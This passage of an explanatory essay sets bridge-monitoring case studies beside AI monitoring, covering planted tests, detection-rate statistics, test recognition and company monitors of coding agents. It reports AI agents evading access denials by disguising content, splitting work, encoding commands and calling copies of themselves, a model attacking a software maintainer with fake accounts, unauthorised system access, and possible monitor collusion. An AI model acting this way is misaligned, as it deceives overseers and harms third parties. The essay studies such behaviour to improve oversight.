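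The process of planting the damage may also have affected the readings. Readings from two gauges shifted one way with the 1.25-inch crack and the opposite way with the 1.50-inch crack. The researchers suspected that they had put the strut back in a slightly different position. If so, part of the change at the nearest gauge may also have come from the strut's new position. They could have checked this by removing and refitting the strut without lengthening the crack.

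### More detection and more false alerts

The Bridge Engineering Center's *Integration of Bridge Damage Detection Concepts and Components* (2013) uses the data from the second specimen to compare four methods:

- The one-lorry method checks each gauge's strain range for each lorry.
- The ten-lorry method checks the average for ten lorries in a row.
- Cross prediction is a revised version of the method in the 2011 report. It checks whether gauges still rise and fall together as they did in the baseline.
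- The F-test method compares 200 baseline lorries with 200 recent ones for each pair of gauges.

For the F-test method, the software draws one straight line through both sets of readings and then a separate line through each set. If the bridge has changed, the separate lines should fit much better. Let S₁ be the sum of squared errors around the single line, S₂ the sum around the two lines, and n the number of lorries, here 400. Then

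F = ((S₁ − S₂) / 2) / (S₂ / (n − 4))

If nothing changes and the errors are independent, F should average about 1. In the baseline period, its average for nine pairs of gauges on the bridge ranged from 4 to 30, so the relations between the gauges were already shifting for reasons other than damage. The researchers therefore set their limits from these baseline values instead of from standard tables.

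They also tried six rules for raising an alert. The simplest is a single reading more than three standard deviations from the average. The others look for patterns, such as eight readings in a row on the same side of the average. These are the results with all six rules, as shares of all the checks the software made:

| Method | False indications on the bridge | Indications beside the crack |
|---|---|---|
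| One lorry | 2.2–3.7% | 52% |
| Ten lorries | 3.6–7.9% | 56% |
| Cross prediction | 7.1–13.6% | 64% |
| F-test | 11.1–29.9% | 73–74% |

The methods that detected more damage also gave more false indications, and every method exceeded the target rate of 0.3%. Much of the excess came from the pattern rules. If readings were independent, eight in a row would fall on the same side of the average about once in 128 checks, or 0.8% of the time. With the one-lorry method, this happened in 7% to 13% of checks on the bridge.

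The ten-lorry averages also show that successive readings were correlated. Averaging ten independent readings should reduce the standard deviation by a factor of about three. At the gauge nearest the crack, it fell only from 8 to 6 millionths, presumably because lorries that crossed close together in time did so in the same weather.

The researchers concluded that the three-standard-deviation rule was best and that the others added little detection. With this rule alone, the one-lorry method met the target. But the counts for each crack length reveal a problem that the overall rates hide:

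| Method | False alerts on the bridge | 1.25-inch crack | 1.50-inch crack | 1.75-inch crack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One lorry | 0.2% | 100% | 99.6% | 0.1% |
| Ten lorries | 0.7% | about 100% | 100% | 2% |
| Cross prediction | 3.2% | 100% | 100% | 83% |
| F-test (one pair) | 7.4% | about 75% | 100% | 100% |

The one-lorry method flagged all 627 lorries that crossed when the crack was 1.25 inches long, but only one of 952 when the crack was longest. The strain beside the crack had moved back towards its normal range. The crack may have relieved the steel next to it, or the refitted strut may have carried a different load. Most of the extra detections by the methods that compared gauges came at the longest crack length.

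The pattern rules are also more useful than the researchers judged. At 1.75 inches, the one-lorry method found eight readings in a row on the same side of the average in nearly all checks (945). Before the damage, the same rule fired in about 20% of checks at that gauge. That is far too often for an automatic alarm, but the rule could still help an engineer decide where to look.

A monitor that catches a small problem won't necessarily catch a larger one. This could also happen with AI systems if an agent that cheats more thoroughly leaves fewer signs. A company should plant cases of several sizes and report the detection rate for each size, because an average can hide a complete failure at one size.

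### A false alert near a possible crack

Two gauges in a web gap of the south girder had high rates of supposedly false alerts, so the researchers inspected the steel there by eye and with magnetic particles, which gather at cracks in magnetised steel. They found a small mark that looked like a fatigue crack, but they did not know how deep it was.

The Bridge Engineering Center had found one of these gauges outside its limits in 60% of groups in April 2010, when the crack was 1.75 inches long. It attributed this to the specimen's influence on the combined scores. However, the ten-lorry method uses each gauge's strain separately, and it still recorded 134 rule violations at this gauge during the two weeks with the 1.75-inch crack, compared with 9 to 42 at the five other bridge gauges in the comparison. The specimen's influence on the combined scores therefore cannot be the whole explanation.

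This does not prove that the monitor found a crack. The baseline came from December and January and the alerts mostly from April, so warmer weather or a drifting gauge could also have caused the shift. The crack might have existed before the baseline, in which case only its growth would have triggered an alert. The researchers could have inspected similar web gaps that had no alerts to find out whether the alerts and the mark were connected. If those gaps had the same marks, the match was probably a coincidence.

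Without the two gauges, cross prediction's false-alert rate under the three-standard-deviation rule falls from 3.2% to about 1.3%. The F-test's rises from 7.4% to about 10%, because its remaining pairs had even more alerts. If the crack is real, the first comparison overstated cross prediction's false-alert rate.

An alert should count as false only after someone has checked it and found nothing harmful. AI companies often calculate a false positive rate from traffic they assume is harmless. Suppose a monitor flags 100 of 100,000 such exchanges, for an apparent false positive rate of 0.1%. If reviewers read all 100 and find that 40 are harmful, the false positive rate is about 0.06%, and the traffic contained at least 40 harmful exchanges. Retraining the monitor to ignore all 100 would teach it to miss exchanges like those 40.

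### Cutting tendons in condemned bridges

Engineers can deliberately damage a real bridge when it is awaiting demolition. This is especially useful for concrete bridges with hidden steel tendons, many of which were built between the 1950s and the 1980s. *Detection of wire breaks in prestressed concrete bridges by Acoustic Emission analysis* (Pirskawetz and Schmidt, 2023) describes the durability of these bridges as a growing problem. Some contain steel prone to stress corrosion cracking, in which wires under tension crack and snap.

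Kaeding et al. (2021) explain that inspectors can hardly see this happening because the tendons are inside the concrete. If such a bridge also has too little ordinary reinforcement, it may have no reserve strength when the tendons fail, and it needs permanent monitoring. *Monitoring prestressing wire breaks with distributed fiber optic sensing* cites the Carola Bridge in Dresden, which collapsed suddenly in September 2024, as evidence that current inspections are inadequate.

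Engineers can monitor the tendons with acoustic sensors or fibre-optic cables. The cables measure small changes in strain along their length, such as those a breaking wire can cause in the surrounding concrete.

Engineers had monitored Munich's Kreuzhof bridges since 2021, and the city had decided to replace them, partly because of the risk of stress corrosion. Shortly before the partial demolition, engineers cut many tendons on two of the bridges to see how the breaks affected the structure and whether the monitors worked. The tests used 68 acoustic sensors and about 1,100 metres of optical fibre, according to the Technical University of Munich (TUM), which coordinated them.

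TUM's description does not give the share of breaks that either system detected. Calculating it would require comparing the alerts with a list of every break's time and location. Separating breaks near a sensor from distant ones would also help, because measurements with hammer blows on large structures suggest that the signal from a break loses 2.6 to 7 decibels per metre. Over five metres, the amplitude would fall to between a quarter and a fiftieth of its original value. A test with most of its cuts close to sensors would therefore overstate the detection rate for the whole bridge.

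Hammer blows are a cheap substitute for cutting wires and produce similar signals. However, a hammer strikes the concrete surface at right angles to the tendon, whereas a breaking wire sends its signal along the tendon from inside. Cutting a wire is closer to a real break, but the engineers know when it will happen. In a fair test, someone who doesn't know the schedule would interpret the data, which would ideally include days when nobody cuts a wire.

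Engineers prepared to damage one half of a steel road bridge in Brandenburg an der Havel before its removal, according to an account in *13. Symposium Experimentelle Untersuchungen von Baukonstruktionen* (Marx, Scheerer and Hampel, 2025). They added 27 accelerometers and used simulations to choose positions suited to the damage they planned to introduce. This makes sense for research into how damage affects vibration. But the owner of another bridge would not know in advance where the damage will be, so the detection rate there would probably be lower.

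Construction work on the same site also tested the sensors, without deliberate damage. Workers vibrated steel beams into the ground next to the half of the bridge that still carried traffic. The sensors recorded the abutments moving in steps of about 0.1 mm, and the engineers could match each step to a particular beam. The sensors could therefore register small movements at known times, but this does not show that the system could recognise damage without a record of those times.

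### How many planted cases a test needs

Suppose a company wants to show that its monitor detects at least 95% of some kind of misbehaviour. If the true detection rate is d and the cases are independent, the chance of catching all n planted cases is dⁿ. The company needs enough cases that a monitor with a rate of only 95% would rarely pass by luck. With the usual limit of 5%, this means

0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 = 58.4

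The company therefore has to plant 59 cases and catch all of them. It can then say with 95% confidence that the detection rate is at least 95%. Higher targets need many more cases:

| Detection rate to show | Cases needed with no misses |
|---|---|
| 90% | 29 |
| 95% | 59 |
| 99% | 299 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 |

To estimate how many planted cases a monitor must catch without a miss, a company can divide three by the miss rate it is willing to accept. The same formula works for false alerts. To show that a monitor flags less than 0.05% of harmless exchanges, a company needs about 6,000 harmless exchanges without an alert.

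A test with 59 cases is strict, because a monitor that detects 99% of cases would miss at least one, and so fail, almost half the time. The company can allow one miss if it plants 93 cases, or two misses if it plants 124. With 93 cases, the 99% monitor would pass about 76% of the time. The company has to choose the number of cases before it starts, because if it kept adding cases until the result looked good, it would pass weak monitors too often.

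By this standard, the Iowa trials provide little evidence about the detection rate for cracks in general. The gauge nearest the damage detected the large crack in the first specimen and all three crack lengths in the second. Even if these were four independent cases, they would show only that the detection rate is at least 47%, because a monitor with that rate would detect all four about 5% of the time. The three lengths were stages of the same crack, so the bound is lower. The hundreds of lorries show only how consistently the monitor reacted to that crack.

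AI companies can make the same mistake by counting many versions of one test as separate tests. Suppose a company plants 60 cases, made up of ten variations on each of six scenarios. If results within a scenario have a correlation of 0.5, a standard correction divides the number of cases by 1 + 9 × 0.5, or 5.5, which leaves the equivalent of about 11 independent cases. Catching all 60 would then support a detection rate of about 76%, compared with 95% if the cases were independent.

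### Planted tests for AI monitors

AI companies can plant cases in several ways. In a staged test, researchers either set up a situation where a model misbehaves or write a record of misbehaviour themselves, then give the record to the monitor. In a red-team exercise, people try to get harmful behaviour past the monitor. In a replay, researchers rerun a recorded case with a different monitor, model or set of instructions.

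These tests measure different things. A staged test can cover rare behaviour, but it includes only what somebody thought of. The Iowa researchers studied one kind of joint with a computer model and still put their notch in the wrong place. Red-teamers can find weaknesses that the designers overlooked, and they adapt when an attempt fails. But because they look for weak points, their success rate does not measure how often ordinary misuse would succeed. Replays start from something that happened, such as the recorded attacks on Beam that Alfano and colleagues replayed, but they usually cover few kinds of case.

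The mix of planted cases can also differ from the mix of real attacks. Google DeepMind's selected Gemini probe missed 8.58% of short attacks and 26.25% of attacks spread over several turns. If a test set contained 90% short attacks and 10% longer ones, the overall miss rate would be about 10%. If real attackers used both equally often, it would be about 17%. The company can correct for this by weighting the results, but only if it knows roughly how often real attackers use each kind.

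One way to check whether planted cases resemble confirmed real ones is to train a simple classifier to tell them apart. With equal numbers of each, guessing would be right half the time, so if the classifier is right 90% of the time, the planted cases differ systematically from the real ones. The difference may be harmless, such as a date format, but the monitor could be relying on it. This check needs a fair number of real cases, so it works best for common kinds of misuse.

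Cases planted in live traffic test more of the system than cases run in a laboratory, but they distort the statistics. Take the AI monitor described earlier, which flags 90 harmful exchanges and about 5,000 harmless ones a day. If the company plants 100 harmful exchanges and the monitor flags 90 of them, its precision seems to rise from 1.8% to 3.5%. The company needs a private list of the planted cases to remove them from its counts. It also has to keep them out of the monitor's training data, or the monitor may learn to recognise the tests.

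A planted test must not cause the harm it imitates. In Iowa, the specimen could break without weakening the bridge. The UK AI Security Institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) describes an AI test that was not separated from real systems in this way. In July 2026, the institute tested Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, with internet access on and the safeguards against hacking off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty" in its own assessment. The institute says no harm resulted.

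Full isolation has a drawback too, because an agent without access to real websites or other people may behave differently from one in normal use. The Iowa specimen avoided this problem because real traffic moved it while its failure stayed local. An AI company could similarly give an agent copies of real projects and accounts while blocking everything it tries to send outside.

### Models that recognise a test

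Steel does not know when engineers are testing it, but an AI model may notice a test and behave differently.

After the July incident, the UK AI Security Institute replayed the scenario with variations. In one, it told the model that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. This did not lower the rate of attacks, which counts against the idea that the model attacked only because it thought nobody real was involved, unless it didn't believe the institute. When the institute asked it separately, the model often said that such an attack would be harmful, so asking a model what it considers harmful is a poor substitute for monitoring what it does.

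The institute also replayed the scenario with newer Claude models, which attacked less often but said more often that they were being tested. They may be safer, or they may have behaved well because they recognised the test.

An invented example shows how hard it is to tell these explanations apart. Let r be the share of runs in which a model recognises the test, and a its attack rate when it does not. If it never attacks in a test it recognises, then

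observed attack rate = (1 − r) × a

Suppose an older model recognises 20% of tests and attacks in 40% of all runs, while a newer one recognises 80% and attacks in 10%. The observed attack rate has fallen by three quarters, but a is 50% for both, so the newer model would be just as likely to attack when it believed a situation was real. If both models had recognised 20% of tests, the same observed rates would mean that a had fallen from 50% to 12.5%.

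Researchers can estimate r by counting the runs in which the model mentions a test, but the model may recognise a test without saying so. In that case, both r and the attack rate outside tests would be higher than estimated. The count could also be too high, because a model might mention a test in passing and behave as it would have anyway.

Recognition also makes the monitor harder to test, because it can only catch misbehaviour that occurs. If a company runs 200 staged sessions and the older model attacks in 40% of them, the company gets 80 cases, more than the 59 it needs. The newer model would provide only 20, and catching all of them would show a detection rate of at least 86%. The company would need about 590 sessions with the newer model to get 59 cases. Those cases might still be unusual, for example if the model attacked mainly in the least realistic sessions, where its actions seemed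 to have no real consequences.

The problem is less serious for a classifier that reads only users' requests, because the text of a planted request stays the same whether or not the model suspects a test. Recorded sessions offer the same advantage when testing a monitor that reads an agent's actions, because the agent can no longer change them. But if the agent recognised a test during the recording, it may have behaved differently than it would in normal use. A monitor that is itself a language model may also recognise a planted case and judge it more strictly than a real one.

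Companies can make tests harder for a model to recognise by building them from copies of ordinary work. They can also compare runs in which the model mentions a test with runs in which it does not, and compare the misbehaviour rate in tests with the rate that reviewers find in a random sample of real sessions. If misbehaviour is much more common in the real sessions, the tests are probably missing something. But a random sample may contain no cases of very rare misbehaviour.

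## What can be concluded when no alert comes

When a check finds nothing, there may be no problem, or the check may be unable to detect it. Part of the Carola Bridge in Dresden fell into the Elbe after engineers had examined the bridge for decades and seen no reason to doubt its stability. They had examined it partly because they knew its steel was prone to sudden breaks.

### Why inspections missed the damage to the Carola Bridge

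The bridge opened in 1971 with three separate concrete decks side by side. Decks A and B carried cars, and deck C carried trams. Most of the tendons in the decks were bundles of 24 steel wires. Bridgeweb reports that one of the last trams of the night crossed at about 2:40 am on 11 September 2024. About twenty minutes later, a 100-metre length of deck C fell into the river, but nobody was hurt.

*Gutachten zur Ursache des Teileinsturzes* (2025), the summary of an expert report for the city, attributes the partial collapse to a single cause, stress corrosion cracking. Hydrogen from corrosion had made the wires brittle. *Die wechselvolle Geschichte der Carolabrücke in Dresden*, by Scheerer, Schacht and colleagues, traces the damage to the construction period. Some tendons lay in their ducts for a long time before workers filled the ducts with mortar, and condensation probably started tiny cracks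 in the wires during that time. Trams and temperature changes then extended the cracks over five decades.

At the section that failed, more than two thirds of the tendons in the deck slab had at most a fifth of their steel intact. Many of the broken surfaces were dark, which showed that the breaks were old. A few had mortar on them, so those wires must have snapped before or while workers filled the ducts.

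Engineers had expected a visible warning. As wires break, the concrete above the pier should stretch and crack well before the deck fails, and a 1996 calculation indicated that the Carola Bridge would do so. Inspectors did record cracks across the deck in 2000, but they were narrow. According to Marx (2025), in slides also titled *Gutachten zur Ursache des Teileinsturzes*, they were less than 0.2 mm wide, and those near the piers did not noticeably change over time.

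Broken wires or creep, the slow deformation of concrete under a constant load, could have caused the cracks. Engineers already blamed creep for a hinge over the river that had sunk by about 30 cm by 1993, so they blamed it for the cracks too. Scheerer and colleagues consider this plausible, but write that nobody considered that wires might have broken unnoticed.

Two features of the bridge kept the cracks small. The section above the pier contained so much steel that the loss of a few wires hardly changed the strain. As deck C weakened, a connection between the decks let it rest on deck B, until the connection gave way.

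The city had followed the rules. Its checks included regular inspections, a load test, and long-term measurements of the cracks and of the gap at the hinge. But none of these measured the condition of the wires, so their agreement was weaker evidence than it seemed. Strut readings at the Nicoll Highway excavation also looked reassuring before the excavation collapsed.

### Detecting wires as they break

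A typical tendon wire has a cross-section of 20 to 40 mm² and a tension of about 1,000 N/mm², so it pulls with a force equal to the weight of two to four tonnes. When it snaps, it sends a vibration through the concrete. *Simulation der Schallemissionen von Spanndrahtbrüchen* (Pirskawetz, Zaripova and colleagues, 2025) states that acoustic sensors can reliably detect this vibration from 10 to 15 metres away. A few dozen sensors can therefore cover a large bridge.

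*Überwachung auf Spanndrahtbrüche an der Elsenbrücke in Berlin mittels der Schallemissionsanalyse (AT)* (Löhr, Kleeberg and Saloga, 2022) describes such a system with 59 sensors on the Elsen Bridge in Berlin, which contained the same vulnerable type of steel as the Carola Bridge. The software emails the monitoring team when at least three sensors along one of the bridge's vertical walls register a signal of the right strength and frequency.

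It locates the break from the arrival times. Suppose two sensors are a distance L apart, the break is between them, and the signal reaches the nearer sensor a time t before the other. If the signal travels at speed v, the break's distance from the nearer sensor is

x = (L − vt) / 2

At the Elsen Bridge, v was about 2,300 metres a second. If the sensors are 12 metres apart and the time difference is two thousandths of a second, the break is 3.7 metres from the nearer sensor. The error can be up to 15% of the sensor spacing, or 1.8 metres here.

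The team then has 48 hours to compare the signal with reference signals and decide whether a wire broke. By 21 December 2021 it had confirmed ten breaks. There were few false alerts, even though crews were demolishing the other half of the bridge.

The engineers chose the sensor spacing by exposing some wires and grinding them down until they snapped. Sensors on the metal duct around the tendon could be up to 12.5 metres apart, but sensors on the concrete could be only up to 8 metres apart. Once a year, a technician breaks a pencil lead beside each sensor and compares the signal with the one recorded at installation. This checks that the sensor is still attached and working, but a sensor that fails just after a check could go unnoticed for almost a year. A backup power supply lasts at least 48 hours.

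The system cannot detect wires that broke before it was installed. Suppose a deck has 100 wires and needs 40 to stay up. The deck has a large reserve if 20 wires have already broken, but if 59 have, two more breaks would bring it down. In either case, the monitor gives no alert until another wire snaps. On another Dresden bridge, over the railway at Königsbrücker Straße, engineers recorded no signs of further wire damage between November 2023 and early 2025. This suggests that the damage is not growing quickly, but it does not show that the damage is small.

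Finding old breaks is much harder. After the collapse in Dresden, specialists magnetised parts of the Carola Bridge's decks and measured the magnetic field at the surface, which changes where steel is broken. Engineers opened three suspicious places and found broken wires at two. In one tendon, nine of the 24 wires had snapped. But they also found broken wires where the scan had shown nothing suspicious. Even under good conditions, the method can detect breaks only if at least 20% of the wires are broken at the same cross-section, so it could miss four breaks in a 24-wire tendon.

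### Ships under the remaining decks

Soon after the collapse, engineers fitted acoustic sensors to decks A and B above the pier where deck C had failed. In January 2025 they extended the monitoring to the whole river section. Laboratories had already found cracks in 25 of the 37 wire samples they had examined by mid-December. TU Dresden's *Expert opinion on the collapse of the Carola Bridge* (2024) reports that Steffen Marx, who investigated the collapse for the city, thought the remaining decks could fall just as suddenly and that full demolition was unavoidable. Engineers considered testing the decks with a trial load but rejected this as too risky.

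The Elbe is an international shipping route, and the wreckage had closed it for four months. The city then let ships pass under decks A and B for limited periods while the sensors were running. Ritter, Zeidler and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that nobody could show by calculation that the decks met the safety standard required for this. The sensors could only detect deterioration from the decks' existing condition.

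In February 2025 the sensors detected further wire breaks in both decks. The Maritime Executive's *Slowly-Collapsing Bridge Disrupts River Navigation in Dresden* (2025) describes a brief closure of the river after a break late that month. When traffic resumed, ships could pass only between 9 and 11 in the morning, with advance registration and only essential crew aboard.

This arrangement depended on a run of wire breaks preceding a collapse by long enough to stop the ships. That was plausible, since tendons usually lose their wires one by one. But deck C had no acoustic sensors, so nobody knew whether its last series of breaks had taken days or minutes. If the Dresden team had needed the 48 hours that the Berlin team was allowed for confirming each break, the monitoring would have been little help to a ship already on its way.

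The restrictions reduced the danger even if the sensors gave no warning. A two-hour window is a twelfth of the day, and each ship spent only a small part of that window under the bridge. The risk probably varied over time, however, because temperature changes strain the remaining wires. Deck C fell on a night when the air had cooled sharply after two unusually hot weeks.

The new breaks and the other investigations led to the decision to demolish both decks. The bridge might have collapsed under the workers preparing the demolition, so engineers installed emergency supports and kept the acoustic monitoring running. By September 2025, crews had largely dismantled all three decks (Pschenitzka 2025, *Spannungsrisskorrosion (SpRK)*).

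### When the absence of alerts is evidence

A lack of alerts is evidence of safety only if the monitor covers the place where the failure would occur, is working at the time, and has a known detection rate for that kind of failure. In Dresden, the first sensors were all installed near one pier, so until January 2025 a wire could have broken farther out over the river, beyond their range.

An AI monitor can also have a gap that nobody notices. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a report by Anthropic, says the company disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month classifier gap and raised its estimate of one category of chemical and biological risk as a result. The absence of alerts in those months gave no information about anything the classifier failed to check.

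A daily planted request could shorten such gaps. If the monitor normally detects 95% of these requests, it would miss two in a row by chance only once in 400 pairs, so two successive misses would be a good reason to look for a fault. The request would have to follow the same route as ordinary traffic. Otherwise, it could keep triggering alerts while the monitor missed everything else.

For a single structure, Bayes' rule shows how much a lack of alerts should change an engineer's opinion. Let r be the detection rate and f the false positive rate. Then

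odds of damage after no alert = odds before × (1 − r) / (1 − f)

Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 10% chance of dangerous damage, and false alerts are rare enough to ignore. If the check detects 95% of such damage, finding nothing lowers the chance to about 0.6%. If it detects only 5%, the chance is still 9.5%. The calculation from 1996 had led engineers to treat the search for wide cracks on the Carola Bridge like the first check, when it was probably closer to the second.

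AI monitors check many separate cases, so a company can also put an upper limit on how common a failure is. Let p be the true share of cases with the failure and n the number of cases checked. Each case has a chance rp of being a real failure that the monitor flags. If the cases are independent, the chance of no such alerts is

(1 − rp)ⁿ ≈ e^(−rpn)

The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%. Since e⁻³ is about 0.05,

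p ≤ 3 / (rn)

For ten million cases without an alert, the limits are:

| Detection rate | Upper limit on the rate | Real events this allows |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 in 3.3 million | 3 |
| 50% | 1 in 1.7 million | 6 |
| 10% | 1 in 330,000 | 30 |
| 1% | 1 in 33,000 | 300 |
| Unknown | None | No limit |

The number of real events in the last column is 3/r, which does not depend on n. Checking a hundred million cases instead of ten million would lower the maximum rate tenfold, but there could still have been six events at a detection rate of 50%. If a single event could be catastrophic, a company should care more about the number of events than about the rate.

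Bridge engineers can use the same formula with time in place of cases. Königsbrücker Straße had about 15 months without a detected wire break. If the sensors would have registered every break, the 95% upper limit on the rate of breaks is 3/15 a month, or 2.4 a year. The formula also assumes that breaks occur independently and at a steady rate, which is doubtful when weather and traffic affect many wires together.

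The detection rate has to be estimated separately, usually from planted cases, and an average rate can still be misleading. Suppose a company thinks there is a 50% chance that its monitor detects 90% of a certain kind of deception and a 50% chance that it detects none. The average is 45%, and the formula would give an upper limit of about seven events. But because the monitor may detect none, the chance of seeing no alerts would be at least 50% however many events occurred, so the company could not set a 95% limit.

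### OpenAI's monitor for its own coding agents

OpenAI faces this problem with the agents that write code inside the company. These agents can use some internal systems, read the code behind the safeguards, and sometimes try to change it. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) describes a monitor that OpenAI had run for five months by March 2026. It uses GPT-5.4 Thinking to read each session, including the agent's reasoning and commands. Within 30 minutes of a session ending, the monitor assigns a category and severity level and sends suspicious cases to people.

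In those five months it checked tens of millions of trajectories, the complete records of agents' sessions. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, many of them during tests by OpenAI's staff. No real conversation triggered an alert at the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for behaviour such as coherent scheming, where a model deliberately works against the people it is supposed to serve.

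Coverage is good, with less than 0.1% of the traffic outside the monitor's reach, mostly from custom or local setups. But if there were 30 million trajectories, an assumed figure within OpenAI's range, up to 30,000 would be unmonitored, and the absence of alerts would not be evidence of how agents behaved in them. These trajectories are not a random sample, because an unusual setup might give an agent different permissions.

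The detection rate is the larger uncertainty. OpenAI says that it cannot yet confidently measure how much misbehaviour the monitor misses in real traffic. The result is compatible with six cases of scheming among the monitored trajectories if the monitor detects half of all scheming, and with 300 if it detects 1%.

Some evidence suggests that the detection rate for evasion attempts is well above zero. In one flagged session, an agent received an "Access is denied" error and tried several ways around it, disguising suspicious content and splitting the work into steps that looked harmless individually, before it gave up and followed the rules. Other agents encoded commands to get past monitors or called other copies of themselves to avoid restrictions. OpenAI reports that the monitor made no mistakes in a test where an agent tried to sabotage code changes, but says this test was easier than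 real use in several ways.

OpenAI also compared the monitor's alerts with reports from its employees. The monitor had flagged every interaction that employees reported independently, and others they had not reported. This comparison is useful because the employees did not choose their cases from the monitor's alerts. Tarre does not give the number of independent reports, but if there were ten, catching all of them would support a detection rate of at least 74% for problems of that kind.

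However, employees mostly report what they can see. Suppose there are 40 incidents, 20 obvious and 20 hidden. Employees report only obvious incidents, and the monitor catches all 20 of these but only two of the hidden ones. The monitor then catches everything employees report, yet it detects only 55% of all incidents and 10% of hidden ones. Scheming would presumably be hidden, so a comparison with employee reports provides little information about the kind of behaviour in OpenAI's highest category.

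Critics also objected that OpenAI uses its latest model to monitor agents that may run on the same model. If that model began to scheme, it might not report itself. An OpenAI researcher who works on the monitoring agreed this was a concern and said the company needed to watch for and measure such collusion. The researcher still favored relying mainly on the most powerful models, and added that OpenAI checks every trajectory several times with different monitors, including older models.

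The older models make the absence of alerts more informative. Suppose the newest model reported none of its own scheming, but an older one would detect 20% of it. The formula would then give an upper limit of 15 events, whereas the newest model alone would give no limit. An older model may be easier to fool, though, and models from the same company could share blind spots because the company trained them in similar ways.

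The researcher also argued that the main problem OpenAI sees is an obsession with completing the task, or appearing to complete it. The flagged cases fit that description, but they are weak evidence against collusion, because a monitor that concealed scheming would leave much the same record, with many over-eager agents and no schemers.

Another critic asked how OpenAI tests the monitor against attacks designed to evade it. The researcher replied that a model would first have to devise such an attack, and that the monitor would probably detect the planning because current models seem unable to control their written reasoning. This argument is reasonable for now, but it depends on the reasoning staying informative, and Google's accidental penalty showed that training can make it less so. The researcher said that testing attacks on the monitor and trying to train models to hide their reasoning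 were a high priority. Published results from those tests would be stronger evidence about scheming than another ten million trajectories without an alert.

### An incomplete search at Anthropic

Anthropic had a problem with coverage in the summer of 2026. Some of its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during hacking tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet.

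According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company looked for such cases in about 141,000 transcripts and disclosed three in July. The AI agent it had used to search for the relevant transcripts had missed a set, which staff found in August while gathering material for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. That set contained a fourth incident, from January.

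The company then searched about 481 million transcripts. Software first selected those with signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed the resulting 9.2 million. This search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

The search found all four known incidents, which is a small test of its detection rate. As in the Iowa trials, four independent cases without a miss would support a rate of at least 47%, which would put the upper limit on undiscovered incidents at about six. But all four came from tests built by the same partner. If they amount to only one independent case, the supported rate falls to 5% and the limit rises to 60. The first stage could also have missed an incident that left no web address or similar sign in the transcript, and Claude would then never have reviewed it.

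The wider search is still much better evidence than the original one, because Anthropic included many kinds of transcript that it had no particular reason to suspect. The best way to strengthen the result would be to plant incidents of different kinds among the 481 million transcripts and count how many reach the final list.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

A company's overall judgement of risk can also depend partly on what its monitors have not found. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) concludes that the company's models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that it does not know about. Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. The report rates the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings as low, up from "very low" in the previous report. Its evidence includes tests of the models' behaviour and monitoring of their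 use inside the company.

In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low as of July 2026. They based this mainly on the limits of the models' capabilities, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or training. They judged Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

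In the review, METR thought that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested, based on examples that the company had left out of the public version. Outsiders cannot check those examples, so they cannot tell how much weaker it is or put a detection rate into the formula.

If a model could not carry out a catastrophic plan, missing the signs of one would not lead to a catastrophe, so a safety argument based on limited capabilities can hold even with a poor monitor. But the argument weakens as models improve. Anthropic's list of limitations includes the possibility that relevant abilities change suddenly as models grow, and that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. A more capable model could therefore be more dangerous without producing more alerts than its predecessor.

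Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but METR says the company made no redactions and that METR changed none of its conclusions in response to the company's comments.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published five days before the review, announced that the company had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, which the reviewers had not had. This access could let METR examine the monitoring records directly, and perhaps plant its own cases among them, instead of judging the monitors from Anthropic's description.

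## Why engineers ignored alerts, and how to tie alerts to actions

A monitor prevents harm only if someone acts on its alerts in time. At the Nicoll Highway excavation in Singapore, work continued for weeks while instruments recorded dangerous changes, until the walls collapsed on 20 April 2004.

### The Nicoll Highway excavation

The trench was for an underground railway. The Land Transport Authority (LTA), a government body, owned the project, and a joint venture of Nishimatsu and Lum Chang designed and built it. Two concrete walls, up to 20 metres apart, held back soft marine clay. Steel struts across the trench kept the walls apart by pushing against walers, steel beams that spread the force along each wall.

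The trench was about 30 metres deep and had nine levels of struts when it collapsed, killing four people. *Case Histories of Failure of Deep Excavation* (Endicott, 2013) reports that an 80-metre length failed completely and the six-lane highway beside it sank by up to 13 metres.

A committee of inquiry traced the collapse to two design errors. The builder used a soil model that overestimated the clay's strength, so the walls were too weak. The connections between the struts and the walers were also too weak. According to the summary of the committee's final report, *Committee of Inquiry Concludes String of Critical Design Errors Caused Collapse* (2005), the strut system had only about half the strength it needed. When the connections at the ninth level failed, the other levels could not carry the extra load.

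Monitoring should have revealed these errors while there was still time to correct them. The section that collapsed had inclinometers in two opposite wall panels and strain gauges on the struts at every level. A computer recorded the strut forces every hour.

### An alarm level relaxed twice

The alarm level for the wall was a limit on its largest movement. When the wall exceeded the limit, the engineers raised it, and they later raised it again. They justified each change with a back analysis, in which engineers adjust a computer model until its results match the measurements.

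Endicott explains that they lowered the assumed strength of the soil until the model gave the right maximum movement. However, the model did not reproduce the wall's curvature, which shows how hard the wall is bending. For a wall that has not yet yielded,

bending moment = EI / R

E is the stiffness of the material, I depends on the wall's cross-section, and R is the radius of the curve. A tighter curve has a smaller radius, so the bending moment is larger.

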